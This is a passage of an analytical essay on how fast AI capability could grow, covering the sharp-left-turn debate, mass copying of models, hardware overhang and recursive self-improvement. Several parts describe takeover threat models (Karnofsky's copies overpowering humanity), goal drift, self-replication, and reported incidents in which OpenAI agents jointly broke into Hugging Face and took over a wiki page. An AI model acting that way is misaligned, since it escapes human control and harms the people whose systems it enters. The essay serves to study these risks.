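| Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime's learning | Counterpart of culture | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, as in Soares's follow-up post | What the system works out while it runs | Knowledge it gains outside training | A jump if its own learning outruns its training |
| Engineers choosing designs and settings, as in Pope's argument | A training run | Human writing in the training data | No repeat of the human jump, because AI has had culture from the start |
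| Engineers writing learning algorithms, as in Byrnes's later work | Learning that continues during use | New knowledge that AI systems build up themselves | A large change, perhaps over a couple of years |

Pope's version fits the language models of 2023 well. Models that reason at length before answering make the comparison between evolution and gradient descent more plausible, because training has given them a process for solving new problems as they run. But developers can train a model on the steps of its reasoning, whereas an animal's memories don't pass into its genes. The model also starts each problem with the general knowledge it already had, while a newborn animal starts without what its parents learned.

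### The replies to Pope

Byrnes shares Pope's doubts about the usual analogy but still expects something like a sharp left turn. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) divides scientific and cultural progress into three parts: people produce and pass on ideas, they select the good ones, and they keep building on those. Pope's argument covers passing on ideas, which language models do well, but Byrnes thinks it leaves out selecting good ideas and continually building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. He thinks the AI models publicly available in January 2025 could not do this to any significant degree.

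In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz starts from Pope's concession that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble human culture, in which people work out better ways to teach and prepare lessons for their children. Pope also says the human case would repeat only if the inner process had billions of times the outer one's resources. Mowshowitz sees no reason for this requirement and thinks it would be enough for the inner process to be better at the tasks that matter.

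Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about when evolution counts as evidence. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from its record. Mowshowitz replies that if this company had built the world's best cars until recently, its record would be some evidence about carmakers in general. He adds that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would expect steadier progress from AI, so the abrupt rise that actually happened must also be some evidence.

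Pope, in a comment on Mowshowitz's reply, restates the question in terms of probability. Suppose there may be some general cause that makes learning processes produce sudden jumps. The odds that it exists, after one learns of the human jump, are

new odds = old odds × P(jump if the cause exists) / P(jump if it does not)

Suppose someone initially gives the general cause a 20 per cent chance of existing and is sure that it would have produced the human jump. If the jump had only a 1 per cent chance of happening without the cause, that person should now be about 96 per cent confident that the cause exists. If the jump had a 50 per cent chance without it, they should be about 33 per cent confident. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain even without the cause, because culture preserved learning that would otherwise have been lost. In that case, their confidence should stay at about 20 per cent.

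His reasoning is valid, but near-certainty is hard to justify when nobody knows why culture took off when it did. Human history should therefore make a jump in AI seem somewhat more likely. The increase would be large only for someone who thinks the human jump was very unlikely without a cause that AI shares.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a sharp left turn. Mowshowitz thinks a takeoff lasting a few years would qualify, given that industrial civilisation took centuries and farming societies millennia. Pope reserves the term for a sudden gain in general ability that also breaks alignment, so a fast takeoff alone would not prove him wrong.

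### Learning during use

Pope's claim that AI has no such loss is strongest for training. In deployment, a chatbot usually loses what it works out in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it, which makes it closer to an animal whose learning is lost when it dies.

A rough calculation suggests that the loss is much smaller than the one Pope describes. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running the finished model takes about two. If a developer uses equal computation for both, the model processes about three tokens in use for every one in training. Saving all of those tokens would give the developer at most four times as much training material. To match the 1.26 billion updates in Pope's estimate, the developer would have to use about 400 million times as much computation to run the model as to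 train it. But tokens differ in value, and one discovery could be worth more than a million pages of ordinary text.

A larger store of saved material helps only if the system can distinguish its good ideas from its bad ones. In the same comment, Pope describes a loop in which a model produces many answers, a judge picks the better ones, and developers train the next model on those. The loop works very well in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in formal mathematics, where software can check a proof. In most other fields, the judge's scores eventually stop reflecting the quality of the answers.

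An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are right, 75 per cent are obviously wrong and 5 per cent are wrong but persuasive. The judge rejects all the obviously wrong answers but accepts all the persuasive wrong ones and only 90 per cent of the right ones. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers that the judge accepted, the results are as follows.

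| Rounds of training | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 14 | 48% |
| 27 | 19% |

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes predicts that a language model that trains on its own conclusions would improve dramatically at first but end up slightly worse than it began, because it would lock in mistakes that lead to further mistakes. But he also thinks people can improve their judgement without an outside source of correct answers, as mathematicians did long before proof-checking software existed. An AI system that could do the same would avoid the decline.

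Letting language models save notes has produced large gains on some tasks. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) let models keep a file of useful methods from one problem to the next, without changing their weights or telling them which answers were right. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10 to 99 per cent after it found and began reusing a short computer program that solved the puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only about 9 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. The notes helped most when a single method worked for every problem and the model could easily check the result.

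Zweiger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, also changed the model's weights. Their model wrote its own study material about a passage, trained on it, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. It got 47 per cent right, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages in sequence, it did worse on the earlier ones, whereas human culture depends on keeping old knowledge while adding to it.

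Memory also seems to matter a great deal within a single task, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with OpenAI's features for managing its context than in the standard set-up.

Together these results reopen part of the gap that Pope considers closed, because systems can now improve by saving what they learn during use. None of them shows a system that keeps improving for months on problems whose answers are hard to check. Such a system would be much stronger evidence for the kind of accumulation that Byrnes expects.

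### Whether aims would survive

Soares's argument also depends on whether a system that goes on learning keeps the aims its developers gave it. Pope's essay lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and he expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings. He thinks engineers might have to adjust a method for a new design, but that the method would rarely become useless. He recommends testing this prediction. Mowshowitz objects that all these methods and advances involve systems of broadly similar ability, so they reveal little about much more capable ones.

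Byrnes illustrates the danger with a story that does not rely on evolution. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them a taste for sweet food, an aversion to pain and other sensible drives, tests them in Africa, and then leaves them alone. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, contraception and drugs that suppress appetite. The drives have not changed, but people have invented options that Ev never considered. Developers who carefully choose an AI system's drives might be surprised in the same way.

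It is less clear whether Ev should be disappointed. Humans have not died out, and most still want children. Byrnes also presents the optimists' case that people can often judge an outcome without knowing how to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still object to making one, so an AI could learn to object long before it knew how to make one.

Ev was also away for 5,000 generations, while developers can inspect an AI system every day and retrain it if its aims begin to drift. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference, but he doubts that people will keep up with systems that constantly develop new ideas.

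## Copying and the growth of AI numbers

Biological newcomers stay few for a long time because each of them has to be born and raised. Even the settlers who wiped out the moa had a population that grew by less than 2 per cent a year. AI systems don't have to start out few. A trained system's abilities are in its weights, which are a computer file, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run another copy.

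A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. The copy then has everything the original learned in training, while a child takes about twenty years to learn an adult's job. Human culture depended heavily on accurate copying, and copies of software are exact. A copy also needs no mate or companions, so it avoids the Allee effects that threaten small groups, and one surviving file is enough to restart the population.

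AI copies reach the carrying capacity in the growth equations almost at once. After that, their numbers rise only as fast as people add hardware or find ways to run more copies on existing hardware.

### The hardware left over from training

Training an AI system takes so much computing power that a developer who has just finished has enough to run many copies of it. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this fact to argue that AI systems could overpower humanity even if they were no smarter than people. He assumed that training a human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for about a year each.

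That would be more than 1,000 times the number of Google employees, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. He set aside the question of why they would turn against people, and wanted to show only that they could win if they did.

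Karnofsky based his two numbers on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values for a system that arrives around 2036. Both numbers are very uncertain. One reader asked how a developer that had spent 99 per cent of its budget on training could afford to run the system. Karnofsky replied that a system this valuable would probably attract at least as much money again.

A smaller training run, closer in size to those of recent years, might use 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the hardware performs

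5 × 10^26 / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second

If each copy needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second, the same hardware can run about 2.9 million copies at once. A model that uses 100 billion weights and produces 100 tokens a second would need that rate, at two operations per weight for each token. Changing the number of operations per copy tenfold in either direction gives the following results.

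| Operations a second per copy | A model that would need this much | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^12 | 100 billion weights, 10 tokens a second | 29 million |
| 2 × 10^13 | 100 billion weights, 100 tokens a second | 2.9 million |
| 2 × 10^14 | 1 trillion weights, 100 tokens a second | 290,000 |

The 2.9 million copies could run for as long as the training did, for a combined running time of about 800,000 years. Karnofsky's total is 400 times larger because his training run is 2,000 times larger, but each of his copies needs five times as much computation.

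Developers now get better answers by letting models reason at length, but this reduces the number of tasks each copy can finish in a day. If a system had to produce 100 times as much text per task to match a person, 2.9 million copies would finish no more tasks than 29,000 copies that could answer directly.

### Copies and human workers

Karnofsky's copies are by definition as capable as a person working remotely. They don't sleep, so each can work 168 hours a week instead of 40. At that rate, 2.9 million of them would work as many hours as about 12 million full-time workers.

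Today's systems are not that capable. The nearest equivalents are agents, which are models that work through long tasks using software tools. In a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46 per cent of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. In October's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded on their own 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. A thousand copies could therefore replace a large team that monitors training runs and still leave the company short of programmers.

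OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much work as ten without. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of the two reports, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work in mid-August. Together, these figures imply that one agent-day would be worth about a fifth of a person's day, and probably less by October, when researchers were using agents more heavily.

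At a fifth of a day each, 2.9 million copies running around the clock would do the work of fewer than 2 million people. The estimate depends on a hypothetical survey question and assumes that the millionth copy is as useful as the first. But it shows that the number of copies can be very different from the number of workers they are equivalent to.

### Chips, electricity and memory

Suppose that an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. These are plausible round numbers for mid-2020s chips. The 100-day training run then needs about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts. If the same chips run 2.9 million copies, each chip runs 20 copies and each copy uses 70 watts, less than a human body uses.

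Running one copy for each of the roughly 5 billion people of working age would take 250 million such chips and 350 gigawatts, about a tenth of the world's electricity. So electricity doesn't rule out that many copies, but people would first have to make the chips and build the power stations.

Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Copies on the same chips can share one set of weights, but each needs its own working memory for the text it has read and written so far. The chip has to read all of that working memory again for every new token. If a copy needs 10 gigabytes of it in a long task and produces 100 tokens a second, the chip must read 1,000 gigabytes a second for that copy. A chip that can read 3,000 gigabytes a second could serve three such copies, although it can do enough arithmetic for 20. The 145,000 chips would then run about 430,000 copies instead of 2.9 million. Developers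 can design models that need less working memory, but a calculation that counts only arithmetic will tend to overestimate the number of copies.

Running agents is also expensive. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked for a total of about 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that price, 2.9 million copies would cost about $1.6 billion a day. A company that ran its own model on its own chips would pay much less than the list price, but it would lose what customers would have paid for the same computing time.

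These limits apply whether people or AI systems start the copies. Evaluators have found AI systems increasingly successful at parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power.

### How many agents run today

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, citing figures the company published in September. That is about 1% of the 2.9 million in the worked example. The count excludes Anthropic's other platforms and all copies serving customers, so it is a minimum for the whole company.

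Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agent time at Anthropic first exceeded human working time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). At OpenAI, agent time did not overtake that of the research staff until June. These changes are very fast by the standards of any biological newcomer, but the figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did.

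People have had trouble keeping up with their agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and they call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that four-fifths of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person to respond. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. While agents depend on people in this way, adding copies partly just lengthens the queue for human attention. This limit would disappear if agents no longer needed help, or if people stopped checking their work.

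METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. Even if agents caused the entire speed-up, tens of thousands of them would have added about as much as a second Anthropic.

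### Returns to more copies

Some work divides easily. A million copies can translate a million documents about as fast as one copy translates one. Other work has steps that must wait for earlier steps, and a formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

Here n is the number of workers and s is the share of the work that they have to do in sequence. If s is 5 per cent, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 16.8 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast. The blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies this ceiling to AI agents. In AI research, much of the waiting is for experiments to finish. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists fixed computing power, which limits how many experiments can run in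 parallel, as one of two main obstacles to very fast progress. It still concludes that AI progress would probably accelerate.

Amdahl's law concerns speed on a task that one worker could eventually finish. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, asks whether more copies can also solve harder problems. He suggests comparing cases by how output grows with the number of agents. If output grows as the square root of that number, doubling output takes four times as many agents, and if it grows as the 0.1 power, doubling takes 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic growth or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more output than the last one did. With logarithmic growth, going from 30,000 agents to 2.9 million would add about as much output as going from one agent to a hundred.

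He also points out that OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grew as a power of token use, the exponent would be about 0.1. But experiments need chips as well as agents, so the researchers may have run short of chips, and some of the extra tokens probably went into better experiments or other work.

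Forecasters who expect explosive progress usually assume much higher returns to research effort. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the effort makes AI software improve 2.6 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says the usual forecasts of explosive progress are incomplete because they consider how quickly research effort grows but not how quickly people learn to use so much of it at once. Naam admits the data are limited.

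The best-known large team of agents is the one OpenAI credits with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time for 88 hours, which is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or some 440 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody has said whether 1,000 agents would have failed, so the result doesn't show that the team had to be so large.

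Comparisons with smaller teams give mixed results. The nine Claude agents, which shared their findings, closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two people had closed 23 per cent. The problem had a numerical score, so the agents could tell which of their ideas worked. In another study, agents took 32 minutes to search mouse-brain data for leads on a disease resembling Parkinson's. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) gives their number as 1,946. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, experts preferred the team's reports to a single agent's in 75 per cent of comparisons, but nobody has yet tested the leads in a laboratory.

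AI agents may get better at coordinating. In 2025, developers got models to cooperate mostly by writing elaborate instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models for teamwork instead. Agents have already cooperated in ways their developers did not intend. METR found that hundreds of OpenAI agents acted together in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki.

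The diminishing returns that Naam describes matter most for research, where everyone is looking for the same few discoveries. They matter less for displacement through ordinary work, because an economy consists largely of separate jobs. If a copy could do a job as well as a person for less money, a million copies could take a million jobs without making any discoveries.

### Shared faults

Members of a biological population differ, so a disease or trick that defeats one may fail against another. Identical copies lack this protection. In the twentieth century, a fungus ruined plantations of the Gros Michel banana, then the main export variety, whose plants were all clones. Likewise, a software flaw or misleading message that defeats one copy of an AI model is likely to defeat the rest.

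Shared faults also weaken the safeguard of having copies check each other. Suppose five checkers each miss a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all miss the same cases, the majority will miss it 10 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand more checkers like them won't help. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they may have different instructions and their output is partly random.

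Copies of an AI may be able to catch their shared mistakes by running code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds ran on Claude models, so many probably had the same weaknesses. Even so, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims. The agents produced few new ideas, but they checked results reliably when they ran the code behind them. The code's output doesn't depend on the checker's judgement, so it can expose a mistake that every copy would otherwise have made.

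## Self-modification and deliberate design

Copying an AI system does not change its design, but people can also change the design deliberately, and AI systems now do part of that work. If better AI systems find improvements faster, each improvement could speed up the next, a process with no close match in evolution.

### Blind and planned change

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection favours only those that help at the time. Evolution therefore has trouble with improvements that need two changes, each harmful on its own, whereas a programmer who understands why the changes belong together can make both in an afternoon. Suppose that in an animal, either change alone cuts surviving offspring by 10 per cent, while both together raise them by 10 per cent. An animal with only the first change starts a line that dies out after about ten individuals on average. If the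 second change arises in one birth in a million, only about one such line in 100,000 ever gets it. Even then, the combination has about a 20 per cent chance of spreading.

Very large populations can overcome this obstacle through sheer numbers. If the first change is also a one-in-a-million event, a billion bacteria would produce the combination about once every 100 generations, which may take only a few days. A population of 10,000 large animals would need about ten million generations.

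Biology also has ways of combining and sharing improvements. In a sexual species, a descendant can inherit two useful mutations that arose in different animals. Bacteria pass genes to one another, sometimes across species, and antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. Yudkowsky claims that natural selection worked the same way however clever its products became. This claim needs a small correction, because the evolution of sex changed how selection worked. But sex and gene transfer only rearrange existing genes, and greater intelligence doesn't make either work better.

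Human culture comes closer to self-improvement. Writing, schools and controlled experiments all made later discoveries easier, including discoveries about how to teach and do research. This feedback loop is slow because each new researcher needs about twenty years of learning, and the human brain has hardly changed.

Evolution and engineering differ in degree, not in kind, since much AI research consists of trying a change and measuring the result. But researchers choose which changes to try, can accept a worse design for a while, and can move a good idea from one system to another.

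### What a system can modify

People use "self-modification" for several activities that differ greatly in what they can achieve. In one, a system rewrites the software around a model, such as its standing instructions, its tools and the code that selects its input text. These changes are quick to make and easy to reverse, but the model's ability limits the gains.

A system can also change its own weights, as Zweiger and colleagues' model did. Such changes are more fundamental, but they can damage what the system has already learned.

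AI systems can also do research on their successors, by writing training code, running experiments or producing data. The system doing this work need not change itself. Training a successor may take months and a great deal of hardware, but every part of the design can be changed.

In most published self-modification experiments, an AI system rewrites the software around a model. Forecasts of explosive progress mostly concern research on successor systems, so success in these experiments is only indirect evidence for those forecasts.

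### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one until language-model agents became powerful. Useful proofs are very hard to get. For example, giving a programming agent an extra tool for running tests may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different set-up, even though the change sounds like an obvious improvement.

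Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with trial. They started with one programming agent, which consisted of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examined records of its own attempts at programming problems and proposed a new feature.
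3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent and put it in the archive if it could still edit code, even if its score had fallen.

The team measured progress on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems in real software projects, and on Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. They also ran the starting agent and the agent that scored best on SWE-bench with other language models, to see whether the improvements depended on the original model.

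| Test and language model | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements were fairly ordinary engineering. Agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose the best attempt. The agent that developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, so it had not just adapted to one test.

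The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 problems the team used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full set. The agent with the highest of many noisy scores tends to have been partly lucky. The SWE-bench scores come from a subset of 200 problems, so the 50 per cent may be slightly too high as well.

The archive helped the search reach better designs by way of worse ones. In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The original system kept a range of agents, and some of the weaker ones turned out to have good descendants, but it had not planned the two drops in score.

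To test for feedback, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. However, the team selected agents by their scores on programming tests and assumed that these scores also reflect skill at self-modification.

The system could not alter the language model's weights, the tests, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, all of which humans had fixed in advance. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the team left open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains. Moving the finished agent from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 added 9.5 points, a gain that came from Anthropic's training and not from the self-modification loop.

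Other systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is a more deliberate way to keep a poor design that may lead to a good one.

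### When self-improvement accelerates

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion is not guaranteed, however, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

To see which effect wins, let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful AI work a fixed amount of hardware can do. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. Then let r be the number of times A doubles when R doubles once. In suitable units,

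A = R^r

If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple their total effort to double the level of the software.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware. Software that is twice as good gives twice as much research effort a day, so dR/dt = A. By the chain rule,

dA/dt = r · R^(r−1) · A = r · A^(2 − 1/r)

The r in front only changes the unit of time, so one can drop it:

dA/dt = A^(2 − 1/r)

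Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(1 − 1/r). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
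| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total. With r at 2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 3.4 years. That is impossible, so the acceleration would have to stop at some point, for example when the software approached the best that the hardware allows.

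Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. If r is 0.8 but the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about two years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial speed-up from automating research separately from r. The model also requires an estimate of how far software can ultimately improve.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When this number is above 1, improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. This isn't tied to a particular level of AI ability, and it can begin before anyone notices progress accelerating. With r at 1.2, successive doublings might take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, a trend that uneven product releases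 could easily hide.

### Estimates of r

Forethought uses a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually detailed development records, and above 1 for some other programs, with wide margins of error. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and Forethought's earlier report both rely heavily on this work, so the estimates do not independently confirm each other.

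Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the same quantity from recent growth rates. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, then

r = ln(yearly growth factor of software) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

They assume that research effort tripled each year, because staff numbers and the computing power for experiments both grew at roughly that rate. They assume that software efficiency also tripled each year, so developers needed a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability. These rates give an r of 1, which is exactly on the boundary.

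Other published estimates of software progress give quite different answers.

| Yearly improvement in AI software | Implied r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, initial training only) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (the largest models, initial training only) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training only) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (the whole development process) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (the whole development process) | 2.1 |

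The data are too poor to show whether r is above or below 1. Companies have published little about how much computation their models have used since 2024. Research effort may also have grown faster recently as companies put large numbers of agents to work, which would lower r for any given rate of progress. And r may change, since researchers could exhaust the easy improvements or find a new area with many of them.

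### Experiments need hardware

The equation assumes that AI researchers can turn their labour into progress without extra hardware. But AI research depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

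One can add this to the equation by letting daily research effort depend on both AI labour and experiments:

dR/dt = A^a · E^(1−a)

E is the computing power for experiments, and a is the importance of labour, on a scale from 0 to 1. With E fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(a − 1/r), so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/a. If labour and experiments matter equally, r has to exceed 2. In a company that spends efficiently, a should equal labour's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, in which case r would have to exceed 3.

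This is a serious objection, because most estimates of r are below 3. But the formula treats the importance of experiments as fixed. Better researchers might test ideas on smaller models, stop hopeless experiments early or get more from each result. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can substitute for the computing used in experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

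Testing ideas on small models works only if the results carry over to large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that past improvements in AI software have mostly helped at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals training computation multiplied by either the software level or training computation itself, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of training computation, raising the software level from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds more hardware.

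Running agents also takes computing power that could otherwise be used for experiments, including tests of the agents' own ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably thought the agents were worth it.

AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training process has two stages that each take half of the computation, and AI makes one stage ten times as efficient. The total computation falls to 55 per cent of the original. Further progress on that stage can't bring it below 50 per cent, so growth speeds up and then stalls unless AI also improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues think fast progress is more likely at first in areas where a computer can easily check the result, such as software and mathematics. AI might then become much better at optimising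 programs while improving slowly at other work.

If more capable AI brings in more revenue, companies could relieve the hardware shortage by buying more chips, which would make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can in principle produce acceleration even if the software loop cannot. But building factories and power stations takes longer than rewriting code, and local opposition can slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data-centre projects collapsed because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

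### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of AI ability cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on figures that AI companies choose to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

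Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

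That is a very quick change in how people work, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The collaborative work presumably goes faster too, but the index does not record by how much. Anthropic also built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint, and used its own models to make the ratings.

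The pace of development appears to have changed less. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it can attribute to AI. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic also gained staff and hardware during that year, so the two findings are compatible.

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are higher but less reliable. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but notes that others at METR disagree (Kwa 2026). If output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code gives twice the output. The inference depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. Checking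 the new code also takes effort, and The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

Surveys have produced larger figures, but people are poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the survey that Anthropic had used in a February report on the risks of automated research, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

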